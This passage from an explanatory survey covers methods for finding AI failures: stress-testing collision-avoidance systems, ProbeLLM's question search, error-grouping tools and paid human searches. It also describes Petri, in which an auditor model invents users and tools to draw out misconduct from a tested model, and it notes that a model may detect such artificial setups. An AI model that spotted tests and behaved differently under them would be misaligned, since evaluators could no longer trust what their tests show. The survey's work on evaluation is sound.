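| Nothing unusual; the car stops 3 m short | 0.531 | −0.63 | −3 | −3.63 |
| One sensor error; the car stops 0.4 m short | 0.059 | −2.83 | −0.4 | −3.23 |
| Two sensor errors; the car hits the pedestrian | 0.0066 | −5.03 | +100 | 94.97 |
| Three changes of pace; the pedestrian runs into the stopped car | 0.0007 | −7.22 | +100 | 92.78 |

Neither of the first two runs is a failure, but the second scores slightly higher because it came closer to failing, and that steers the search towards sensor errors. Both collisions score far above the safe runs, and the more probable one scores highest. Without the bonus, the uneventful run would score higher than both collisions, and the search would gain nothing by finding one. The published crossing example avoids this with a penalty of 100,000 for any run that ends without a collision.

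Which of the two collisions ranks as more likely depends on what the tester assumes about pedestrians. If abrupt changes of pace had a probability of 0.3, the last run, in which a pedestrian runs into a stationary car, would have a probability of about 0.02, and the sensor failure about 0.003. The search would then return the last run, and the engineers would learn nothing about their sensors.

### Near-collisions in the air

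Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb, descend or hold level when another plane comes too close. While the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to succeed TCAS, Lee and colleagues were on the team that validated the new system and searched prototypes for near-collisions.

The team took 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model based on radar records of American airspace. Both planes carried ACAS X. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three, and the search varied how they flew otherwise. It found a near-collision from 18 of the 100 positions. This is not a failure rate, because the team chose positions that were likely to lead to a conflict and the search then tried to make each encounter as dangerous as possible.

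The better evidence for tree search is a comparison with random simulation. Lee and colleagues ran both methods for the same amount of time on the same laptop. Random simulation found no near-collisions at any of the time limits they tried, while tree search found more as the limit rose.

Many of the failures had several causes at once. In one, the planes were turning towards each other and crossed in altitude after ACAS X issued an instruction but before the pilot responded. The plane told to climb was by then below the other, so following the instruction took it towards the other plane. In other cases, a plane flying level suddenly dived or climbed towards the other. Lee and colleagues think these cases are even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots receive an early warning of nearby traffic that the simulator left out. The simulator also left out sensor noise, so the search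 could not have found failures caused by it.

With three aircraft, this time arranged in a circle and flying towards its centre, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these runs, ACAS X gave all three pilots the same rate of climb, so the planes converged without gaining any vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. A plane that receives contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they pass above and below it, but here all three planes received contradictory messages. The developers already knew of the fault and were working on it. The result supports the method, because the search found a real weakness without guidance on where to look, but it is weaker evidence that such a search can reveal faults the developers don't know about.

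For the remaining starting positions, the search found no near-collision and returned its best run. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether failure was impossible from those positions or the search missed one. Testers can at least measure how thoroughly they searched. One measure in the survey is the size of the largest region of possible disturbances that contains no tested run. It is hard to calculate when there are many disturbances, and the search would still miss a failure region small enough to fit in the gaps between tested runs.

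### Failures of one system and not another

A developer about to replace a system mostly wants to know what the new version gets wrong that the old one got right. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one containing the new system and one the old. The reward adds the usual bonus when the new system fails and subtracts the same amount when the old one does. If neither fails, the reward is higher the closer the new system came to failing and the further the old one stayed from failing.

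Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions for near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 were near-collisions, from 10 starting positions. When they swapped the two systems, they found 39 near-collisions that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X, from 22 starting positions. They find it reassuring that this agrees with ordinary random simulation, in which ACAS X lowered the risk of near-collision by 17% to 54%, although the results agree only in direction. A count of search results depends on how the search ran, and several runs from one starting position may be versions of the same event, so the number of starting positions is the better guide.

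The individual cases are more useful than the counts. In one, a plane was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both pilots early enough, but ACAS X warned too late. ACAS X holds back warnings on purpose, and in one large set of simulated encounters it issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS. The differential search showed that the designers were giving up some safety in very steep climbs and descents in exchange. They could then judge whether such manoeuvres were common enough to matter.

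In other cases, ACAS X did better than TCAS. In one, two planes approached head-on at the same height, and TCAS gave its first instructions just as they crossed in altitude. Each response came too late to fit the new situation, so TCAS reversed its instructions, and the planes crossed three times before the near-collision. ACAS X acted slightly earlier and did not reverse its first instructions.

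Waymo's school-bus fault arrived with a software release, and this method is meant to catch such regressions. A search comparing that release with the previous one might have found the fault on the first simulated street with a stopped school bus. But the simulator would have needed school buses that stop and extend an arm, and the failure set would have needed to include illegal passes as well as collisions. A search can find unforeseen conditions that lead to a failure, but someone must first define that kind of failure.

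### Repeats and unavoidable crashes

Adaptive stress testing tends to find the same failure repeatedly, and often one that no driver could have prevented. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, demonstrated both problems by simulating two cars approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on either side. They asked for 25 failures, and in all 25 the first car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian moved too close to it.

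Both faults follow from the original reward. Once the program has found a failure, it can increase its reward only by making that failure more probable, so the reward doesn't encourage it to search for different failures. The reward is also the same whether the car or the pedestrian caused the crash.

To get more variety, Corso, Du and colleagues increased the reward for failures that differed from those already found. They divided each path into the same number of segments, took the centre of each segment, and averaged the distances between corresponding centres. The larger that average, the larger the reward. With the same number of search steps, the results changed as follows:

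| Cause of the failure | Original reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the driving software, compared with none before. Most were still the pedestrian's doing.

For the unavoidable crashes, the team used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules under which no collisions would happen if everyone obeyed them. The rules define a safe distance between road users and say how each must respond once the distance is too short. For a car travelling at speed v₁ behind another at speed v₂, the safe distance is

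d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B,

where ρ is the reaction time, a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, b is how hard it must then brake, and B is how hard the front car might brake. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Corso, Du and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the run.

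In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the original reward mostly produced collisions in which the car was not at fault. In a typical one, the car slowed and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, the car had behaved improperly in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

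Whether a failure counts as the car's fault now depends on the numbers in the formula. Corso, Du and colleagues set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car had no delay. With the braking and acceleration limits they chose, a car at 12.5 metres per second behind one at 11.1 would need a gap of only 2.4 metres, compared with about 17 metres if the reaction time were one second. A developer that picked lenient values would find fewer failures that counted as the car's fault, and the team warns industrial users to choose the values with care. The team tested the two changes to the reward separately and left combining them to later work.

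Other remedies change how the surrounding traffic may behave. The survey describes a method that subtracts reward when other vehicles break traffic rules, which stops the search from relying on reckless drivers. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) used motorway scenarios where the search chose whether each of the eight nearest vehicles would change lane, accelerate, brake or do nothing. Nobody had a good probability model for these choices, because each driver's choice depends on what the others do. People therefore labelled simulated situations as dangerous or safe, and a classifier trained on those labels supplied the reward.

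In one of Du and Driggs-Campbell's two scenarios, the median share of a run that was unsafe under the safety rules was 32% with their search, up from 21% with a search guided by the distance to the car ahead. But they had dropped probability from the reward, so their search returns failures that involve more dangerous driving and may be less likely to happen.

### ProbeLLM

The same approach works on language models, and for factual questions it needs no simulated world, because the question itself is the disturbance. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which question to ask a model next. The search starts from questions in existing benchmarks that the model got wrong. Each point in the tree records a question, its correct answer, the model's answer, and whether the model failed.

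At each step the search either broadens or narrows. To broaden it, ProbeLLM groups the questions tried so far by topic and has a second language model, the generator, write a question on a different topic. To narrow it, ProbeLLM has the generator alter an earlier question slightly, for example by changing a name or a quantity. The generator can search the web and run Python code to find the correct answer. A judge, also a language model, then compares the tested model's answer with the correct one.

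ProbeLLM uses nearly the same formula as adaptive stress testing to choose where to search next, with the share of failures in place of the average reward. Suppose one question has led to 10 variations, 6 of which the model failed, and another to 2 variations, 1 of which it failed. With 12 visits in total and the constant set to 1, the first scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10 and the second 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61. ProbeLLM continues from the second, although its failure rate is lower, because two attempts are too few to estimate that rate reliably.

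ProbeLLM then groups the failures by subject and kind of mistake. For each group, a language model describes the weakness, using typical failures and pairs of very similar questions, one that the tested model got wrong and one that it got right. The pairs show where the weakness stops, which keeps the description from being too broad.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 search steps on each of five benchmarks. The models got 31% to 90% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. Because the search keeps returning to whatever a model gets wrong, these rates measure how efficiently the search finds failures, not how often the model fails in use or even on the original benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 38% to 67% of those from an earlier tool, AutoDetect. Each question cost less than ten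 US cents to produce and check.

ProbeLLM also found more kinds of failure than the benchmarks did. For DeepSeek V3.2, the benchmark errors formed 4 groups and the failures ProbeLLM found formed 10. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the numbers were 2 and 11. But in the five models for which Huang and colleagues give the figure, between 32% and 51% of the failures ProbeLLM found didn't fit into any group, so they may be scattered mistakes rather than blind spots.

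The search found fewer failures in newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, failed 75% of the questions and had 16 groups of failures. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, failed 29% and had 5 groups, one of them about a fine point of spectroscopy. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses of advanced models are increasingly confined to narrow specialities.

Their other results make that conclusion less secure. The search found 10 groups of failures in GPT-5.2 when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, and 10 again when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. The number of kinds of weakness a model appears to have therefore depends partly on which model writes the questions. Llama's questions also produced more errors than Claude's in all four models that Huang and colleagues tried with both. Perhaps Llama wrote harder questions, or perhaps it more often labeled a wrong answer as correct.

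Wrong reference answers matter more as the tested models improve. Human reviewers checked a sample of ProbeLLM's questions and found the reference answer correct about 94% of the time. If the other 6% all counted as failures, they would make up about a fifth of GPT-5.2's 29% failure rate. In the same check, the judge agreed with the reviewers every time.

Developers can also use the failures to improve a model. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mix of questions the models had got wrong and questions they had got right. Both models improved on the kinds of question the search had identified as difficult, and their results on ordinary benchmarks held steady. The gains levelled off after 150 to 200 training examples.

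### An auditor that plays the user

ProbeLLM asks single questions with known answers, but many failures of language models appear only in longer conversations. Petri, the Anthropic tool whose ranking of 11 models nearly matched the one from ordinary chats, looks for failures over whole conversations. A tester writes a few sentences describing a situation to explore. A language model called the auditor then writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores it for signs of misconduct.

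The auditor has the same role as the search program in the crossing example, which moves the pedestrian and disturbs the sensors. The aircraft simulator drew on a large body of radar data, but an auditor can make up a company, its staff and its email as it goes along. This is easier but less realistic, since the invented world may contain details that no real one would, and a model may detect them.

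A more basic difference is that neither ProbeLLM nor Petri has a p(**x**). Lee and colleagues could ask which near-collision was most probable because they had a statistical model of how pilots fly. ProbeLLM has no model of what people ask, so it does what the survey calls falsification. It can show that a model makes mistakes in spectroscopy, but a firm running a customer-service chatbot would also want to know whether its customers ever ask about spectroscopy. A developer can check this in its logs. An outside auditor would have to estimate it from public conversation datasets such as WildChat, which contain little of the agentic work that Petri simulates with invented tools.

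## The case for sorting errors into describable groups

A developer can collect thousands of failures from a search program or from users' complaints and still not know what to fix. Testers who favour sorting errors into groups consider the work unfinished until someone can describe what the failures have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a camera system for self-driving cars. A folder of stop signs that the system missed suggests no remedy, but a developer who knows that the system misses stop signs in snow can collect more pictures from snowy regions or delay the launch there.

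Looking only at the worst single errors can also mislead. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) examined a program that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Nearly all of its largest errors came from mistakes in the data, where a review's star rating contradicted its text. One such review called a CD "a waste of money" but carried four or five stars. Grouping similar reviews showed that the program consistently labelled Spanish reviews as negative, because it had learned only from English sentences.

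### Groups named in advance

The simplest way to sort errors is to name the groups before the test. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, comparing results for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In the two existing test sets they examined, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so they built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

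The older test sets could hide such a gap. Buolamwini and Gebru found that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one set. Misclassifying 34.7% of these women would lower a program's overall accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. In the new set, where they made up 21.3%, the same error rate would lower it by about 7.4 points.

According to Johnson and colleagues, the audit informed campaigns that led to fundamental changes in how developers assemble face datasets, and it contributed to a public debate about how to govern face recognition.

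But a tester who names the groups in advance can find weaknesses only in those groups. The parliamentary portraits were evenly lit and showed people facing the camera, so they could not have revealed a weakness on faces in profile or in shadow. d'Eon and colleagues trained a gender classifier on a more varied collection and used a program to search for groups that the classifier handled badly. The program found faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly hidden, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The collection had labels for age, race and gender but none for pose or shadow.

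Naming more groups soon becomes impractical, because each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations. Ten features give 1,024 groups, so a test set of 10,000 pictures would average fewer than ten per group.

### How a program finds groups that nobody named

Slice discovery methods are programs that look for groups of inputs on which a model performs poorly, without labels for the features that define those groups. They do need test data with correct answers, and most follow the same steps.

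1. A neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Similar inputs tend to get similar vectors, so two photographs of giraffes behind trees should end up close together.
2. The program groups inputs by likeness and error together. Likeness alone could produce a group of giraffes behind trees on which the system does perfectly well, while error alone would mix giraffes with trains.
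3. A person, or another model, describes what the members of each group share.

Three well-known methods carry out these steps differently:

| Method | Source of the vectors | How it forms a group | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | The tested system | Searches for the region with the highest average error | A person |
| Domino | A separate network trained on pictures and text | Clusters by vector, correct answer and the system's answer | The program, from a stock of phrases |
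| PlaneSpot | The tested system, reduced to two numbers | Clusters by the two numbers and the system's confidence | A person |

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, searches the space of vectors for a region of high error. It gives each input a weight

k = max(1 − τd², 0),

where d is the distance between the input's vector and the centre of the region, and τ sets how narrow the region is. An input at the centre has a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge has 0.75, and one outside has 0. The program moves the centre and changes τ to make the weighted average error as high as possible. Without a further condition, it could shrink the region onto the single worst input, so the weights must add up to at least a set share of the data, which the team put at 2% for pictures and 5% for other data. To find another group, the program discounts the errors it has already covered and searches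 again.

Spotlight found the Spanish reviews and the faces in profile. It also reports more ambiguous results on chest X-rays and a set of reading questions.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) produces its own descriptions of groups. It takes its vectors from a network trained on pictures paired with text, such as CLIP. The network gives similar vectors to a picture and a phrase that fits it, so Domino can describe a group by finding the phrases closest to it.

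A tool that sorts errors into describable groups is meant to find weaknesses like this one from medicine. Some programs for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to look for chest drains, the tubes doctors insert as treatment. The programs therefore often made mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Hospital records may not list the absence of a drain, so nobody could simply look up the programs' accuracy on those patients.

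To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known weak group. In some cases the group was rare in the training data, in others the model could rely on a misleading cue such as the drain, and in others many of the group's labels were wrong. Domino found 36% of the weak groups, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and named the group exactly in 35% of the cases.

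Plumb and colleagues developed PlaneSpot, which reduces each vector to two numbers because clustering is usually easier with fewer dimensions. It ranks its groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A group with 10 errors among 20 pictures scores 5, and one with 30 errors among 100 scores 9, so the larger group comes first despite its lower error rate.

A developer can also plot the two numbers on a map and look for groups by eye. When Plumb and colleagues did this for several public image collections, many known blind spots showed up as small or oddly shaped patches that a standard clustering program would probably miss.

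### How a tidy group can be false

A group can be easy to describe and consist entirely of errors without being a blind spot. In the zebra example from the first section, the classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, but a tool that returns only the classifier's errors makes it appear to fail on all of them. Checking that every returned picture shows zebras with people would not reveal the mistake, because they all do.

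If a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people and also on 90% of other pictures, that group is not a weakness. A developer who treated it as one might spend money on more such pictures and leave a real weakness unrepaired.

### SpotCheck: planting blind spots to test the tools

To check how often a tool for finding blind spots is right, researchers need to know the system's true blind spots, and nobody has a complete list for a real system. Plumb and colleagues therefore created SpotCheck, which plants blind spots in a classifier. It generates pictures of simple shapes and trains the classifier to decide whether each picture contains a square. The researchers choose a description, such as "a square and a circle", and mislabel every training picture that fits it, so the classifier learns to fail on those pictures. Its accuracy was near zero inside the planted blind spots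 and about 99% outside them.

A group that a tool returns counts as genuine if at least 80% of its pictures belong to one planted blind spot. The tool finds a blind spot if its genuine groups together contain at least 80% of that blind spot's pictures. The discovery rate is the share of planted blind spots that the tool finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that are not genuine.

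The team tested four tools on 100 such classifiers, each with one to three blind spots. The fourth tool, Barlow, sorts pictures with a decision tree. They then planted blind spots such as "elephants with people" in classifiers trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Because that task is harder, they lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. These are the average results:

| Tool | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
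|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

All four tools did much worse on photographs, even with the lower thresholds. Spotlight's performance dropped the most, leaving it well behind Domino, which it had beaten on shapes. This is partly because Domino's vectors come from a network trained on very similar photographs. PlaneSpot came first in both tests, though the same team designed PlaneSpot and the tests.

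The tools found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had several, and a common fault was merging two separate blind spots into one group. Most of the tools also did worse on narrowly defined blind spots. Missing a blind spot can do further harm because repairing a known one can make another worse, as Plumb and colleagues point out, citing earlier work.

The test's design keeps the false discovery rates low, which makes them less reassuring. The classifiers were right on about 99% of the pictures outside the planted blind spots, so they made very few stray errors that a tool could assemble into a false group. An ordinary system makes many such errors. The team could not measure false discovery on photographs, because a group that matches no planted blind spot may still be a real weakness that nobody planted.

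### What people conclude from the groups

Someone still has to look at each group and describe the weakness. Johnson and colleagues tested how well people do this. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on an ordinary object detector, with no planted faults, and took 20 groups of photographs from each method. In these groups the detector had often missed an airplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. For comparison, they made 20 more groups by drawing the detector's misses at random.

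Fifteen computer science students with machine learning experience took part. Each saw 20 photographs from each of 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced the groups. For each group, they wrote down where they thought the detector did badly and marked the photographs that fitted their description. This gave 180 descriptions, three for each group.

The researchers then checked whether the descriptions were correct. For each one, they looked for up to 40 matching photographs, including those on which the detector had succeeded. They kept the 136 descriptions that had at least 15 matches. A description counted as correct if the detector was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on the matching photographs than on comparable photographs of the same object.

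| Source of the groups | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random misses was statistically significant. People who looked through an unsorted sample of errors still described a real weakness 35% of the time.

Descriptions that fitted more of a group's photographs were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups, so a developer would have gained nothing by keeping only the most coherent groups. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools pick out the failures within a kind of picture and leave out the successes, as with the zebras.

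People also disagreed about what they saw. All three viewers gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the tools' groups. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions.

About half of the descriptions that participants wrote from PlaneSpot's groups were wrong, although only 2% of its groups were false in the SpotCheck test. The two figures measure different things, so a developer can't use the second to judge how often to believe what someone concludes from a group. The participants were students looking at everyday objects, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better. The students also had to describe every group, though several said they wanted to see more photographs, while a developer could decline to guess.

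### Confirming a group on fresh data

The remedy is to treat every description as a guess and test it on new cases. The tester writes the description down first, then collects cases that fit it and that neither the tool nor the tester has seen. The sample must include the cases the system gets right. Johnson and colleagues drew their sample from the same collection the tools had searched, but a developer should use a separate one.

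How many cases are enough? Suppose a detector misses an object in 20% of photographs, and a tester suspects that it misses 40% in a described group. Before looking at the results, the tester should decide how many errors will count as confirmation. A reasonable choice is the smallest number that a group with the ordinary 20% error rate would reach less than 5% of the time. The binomial distribution gives these figures:

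| Fresh cases | Errors needed to confirm | Chance that an ordinary group passes | Chance that a truly weak group passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 2% | 39% |
| 40 | 13 | 4% | 87% |

With 15 cases, the tester would fail to confirm most real weaknesses of this size. With 40, an ordinary group would produce 8 errors on average and a weak group 16, a difference that is usually large enough to tell them apart. Confirming a smaller weakness would take more cases.

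Collecting 40 cases can take a lot of work if the group is rare. If 3% of the photographs show fog, the tester would have to look through about 1,300 new photographs to find 40 foggy ones.

Tools also return many groups, and each one tested adds to the chance of a false confirmation. If a tester checked 20 false groups with 40 cases each, about one would pass by luck. If the tester then checked each passing group with 40 new cases, the chance of any given false group passing both tests would be about one in 500.

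How a tester finds matching cases can also distort the result. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to search for photographs that fitted each description. Their detector found broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP rated most typical of broccoli, but in only 58% of all the photographs that contained any. CLIP probably favours clear, unobstructed views, which are also easier for a detector. Comparing a CLIP sample of a weak group with the average for all broccoli might therefore have hidden the weakness, so the team used CLIP to choose both the group sample and the comparison sample.

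### Newer methods

Much of the work of confirming a group of errors is done by people, who have to decide whether each case fits the description. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, try to reduce this work by having a program choose which cases to ask about. They give the example of two errors by GPT-5, which answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both errors would make sense if the model associated cold places with the north. In active slice discovery, a person confirms that two such errors belong together, and the program learns from each answer which errors belong in the group. The most effective strategies ask next about the cases the program is least certain about.

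They tried this on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, using the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. For a group called "disagree", based on readers' reactions, the best program judged with 85.8% accuracy whether a comment belonged, using labels for 250 of the 12,504 comments (2%). Groups based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easy to learn from a few hundred labels, perhaps because the comments in each group share vocabulary. For some groups based on reactions, accuracy hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

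The 85.8% measures how well the program recognises members of the group, not how often the language model fails on them. It can also be misleadingly high, because a program that always answered "no" would be highly accurate for a rare group. People had defined these groups beforehand, so the experiment shows that a program can learn to recognise a known group with few resources, but not that it can find an unknown one.

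Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple (2025) reverse the usual order in *GH-ESD* by starting with the descriptions. A language model writes guesses about where an object detector will fail, such as "bicycle at night". Some guesses come from the model's general knowledge and others from captions of the dataset's pictures. A second model then scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the guess. GH-ESD keeps a guess if errors become more common as the score rises. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars", for which the errors followed no consistent trend.

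To test the method, three senior researchers wrote descriptions of weaknesses in existing detectors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. Of the ten cases that GH-ESD ranked highest for each known weakness in object detection, an average of 73% belonged to that weakness, compared with 63% for HiBug2, a tool that gives objects simple tags and searches for combinations with many errors. GH-ESD's 102 descriptions covered 90% of the known weaknesses, and 74% of the descriptions matched one. HiBug2's 3,666 combinations covered 71%, and 36% of the combinations matched one. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged these matches and wrote GH-ESD's guesses.

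The test also favours the tools in the same way SpotCheck does. The team replaced every error outside the known weaknesses with the correct answer, so no stray errors could form false groups. GH-ESD also checks its guesses on the same pictures it searches, so a developer would still have to confirm them on new ones.

One of the Apple results does support naming groups in advance. Using only the guesses from general knowledge lowered the figure from 73% to 62%, while using only the guesses from the dataset lowered it to 21%. A well-informed guesser could therefore have listed most of the known weaknesses beforehand. This may be partly because experts wrote the test's list of weaknesses, and they would tend to describe the kinds of problem that experts recognise.

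The best evidence that describing a group of errors helps fix them also comes from this work. After finding that detectors often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person, the team retrained a detector with extra weight on such pictures. Its average precision (a standard score out of 100) on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Retraining on all bicycle pictures without the extra weight raised it only to 28.6.

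A group's description can still be too broad to identify what causes the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with models that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then choose an answer from those concepts alone. A tester can change one concept and see how the answer changes. CB-SLICE uses such changes to find the concepts that contribute most to the model's errors, then groups the errors by those concepts.

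One test of this approach used Waterbirds, a benchmark in which land birds usually appear against land and water birds against water. Researchers commonly treat land birds over water as a weak group, but the model got about 80% of them right. In one group of errors, the model had misjudged land birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. A developer who knew only about the background might have collected many more pictures of land birds over water without correcting the mistake about size.

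On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE scored 83% on the same ten-case measure, compared with 62% for Domino on the same model. But CB-SLICE works only on models built around named concepts, and someone has to supply labels for those concepts. It also forms its groups entirely from errors, so it can make the zebra mistake.

Scores from different papers are a poor guide to which tool to buy or build. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues at Apple report a score of 100% for Domino on the ten-case measure, while Konforti and colleagues report 53% on an ordinary network. Part of the difference may be because Konforti and colleagues changed the data used to set up the tools so that it excluded hints about the weak groups, since a developer would not normally have such hints.

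Zhang and colleagues at Apple acknowledge that slice discovery depends on what the test data contain, and that a model's list of guesses may never be complete. They expect that finding more weaknesses will require people who know the field to work more closely with automated tools.

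## The case for people who look for failures by hand

A program that searches for failures can cover only the space its makers defined. A simulation can't reveal a failure caused by something it leaves out, and a slice discovery tool can't find failures on pictures missing from its test set. Testers who search by hand argue that people can get past both limits. Someone who knows the work can try a case that nobody collected, and can see that a result is wrong even if it fits no known category of failure. The NYU Center for Data Science likewise says that people are much better than learning systems at judging where a data set may have gaps.

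### Paying people to beat the machine

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost turned this idea into a paid game. Their example is a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. A classifier scores each page, and if it scores a hateful page as harmless, the firm may never find out.

Random checking is a slow way to find rare errors. Fewer than one web page in a thousand contains hate speech. Suppose a hate-speech classifier is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. A random sample of 20,000 pages would contain about 20 hateful pages, and the classifier would miss one of them. To find it, reviewers would have to read all 20,000 pages, and they would also find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged as hateful. Many firms therefore check the pages on which the classifier is least sure. That finds more errors, but it steers reviewers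 away from unknown unknowns, where the classifier is confident and wrong.

The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Other people, whom the team trusted, judged what each page contained.

At first, players of the game waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had won, so the team began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Players then brought in mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those are much easier to find than hate speech it has missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them. The team then gave each kind of error its own task and paid more for errors the classifier was more confident about, with the full 50 cents only for those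 where it was almost certain.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the game with a random check that drew equal numbers of pages from each confidence band. This kind of check finds more errors than a plain random sample.

| Classifier | Errors among pages from players | Errors among pages from the random check |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |

The errors that players found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the classifier had been fully confident that the page was harmless, while in most errors from the random check it had only narrowly chosen the wrong label.

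The percentages make the game look a little more efficient than it was. Players saw the classifier's answer before they submitted a page, so the 27% leaves out any pages they tried and dropped. Reviewers had to judge about four pages for each error instead of eleven, but the 27% doesn't measure how long the players spent looking.

The errors that players found probably follow patterns, which suggests they are blind spots and not just oddities. The team trained a new model on these errors to tell missed hate speech from false alarms, and the model did well on errors it had not seen. It would have had little to learn from unrelated oddities.

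### Letting a program choose what people check

In the game, the players do all the searching. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues used a program for most of the search and asked people only to label the cases it picked. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on black dogs and non-black cats. Such a classifier can learn to rely on colour alone and label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Their method searches for such errors in four steps.

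1. The program takes every picture that the classifier labelled "cat" with a confidence above a threshold, which the team set at 0.65.
2. It divides these pictures into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and describes each group by the features its members share.
3. A person labels one picture from each group.
4. The program then keeps choosing a group, and the person labels a random picture from it, until the budget of labels runs out.

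In the fourth step, the program chooses between groups that have already produced errors and groups it has barely tried. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines, and the program solves it with much the same formula as adaptive stress testing. It scores 1 point for each error it finds and subtracts a fifth of the cost of checking each case.

A group of pictures runs out, unlike a slot machine. Each error the person finds leaves fewer in the group, so Lakkaraju and colleagues gave older results less weight. In a group of 20 pictures, the first label counts about half as much once the person has labelled 10.

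On the cat and dog pictures, the program often picked images for review from a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs. It seldom picked white cats, which the classifier had been trained on. Given the same groups, the team's selection rule did better than the alternatives on three of four data sets, and an older rule did slightly better on the fourth. These experiments used the data's existing labels instead of a human reviewer, so they did not account for human mistakes or fatigue.

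The method works only if the recorded features can separate failures from successes. The team admits that if they can't, no program would do better than a blind search. The method also gives up much of what made the game attractive, because a person who labels the pictures a program picks can't add a white dog to a collection that has none.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a way to restore that contribution. A program generates simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident predictions. Workers are then given a rule and try to think of a case that meets the rule's condition but that the model gets wrong. For the pet classifier, the rule might be "a white animal is a cat", and most people would think of a white dog within seconds.

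### Learning from a supervisor's corrections

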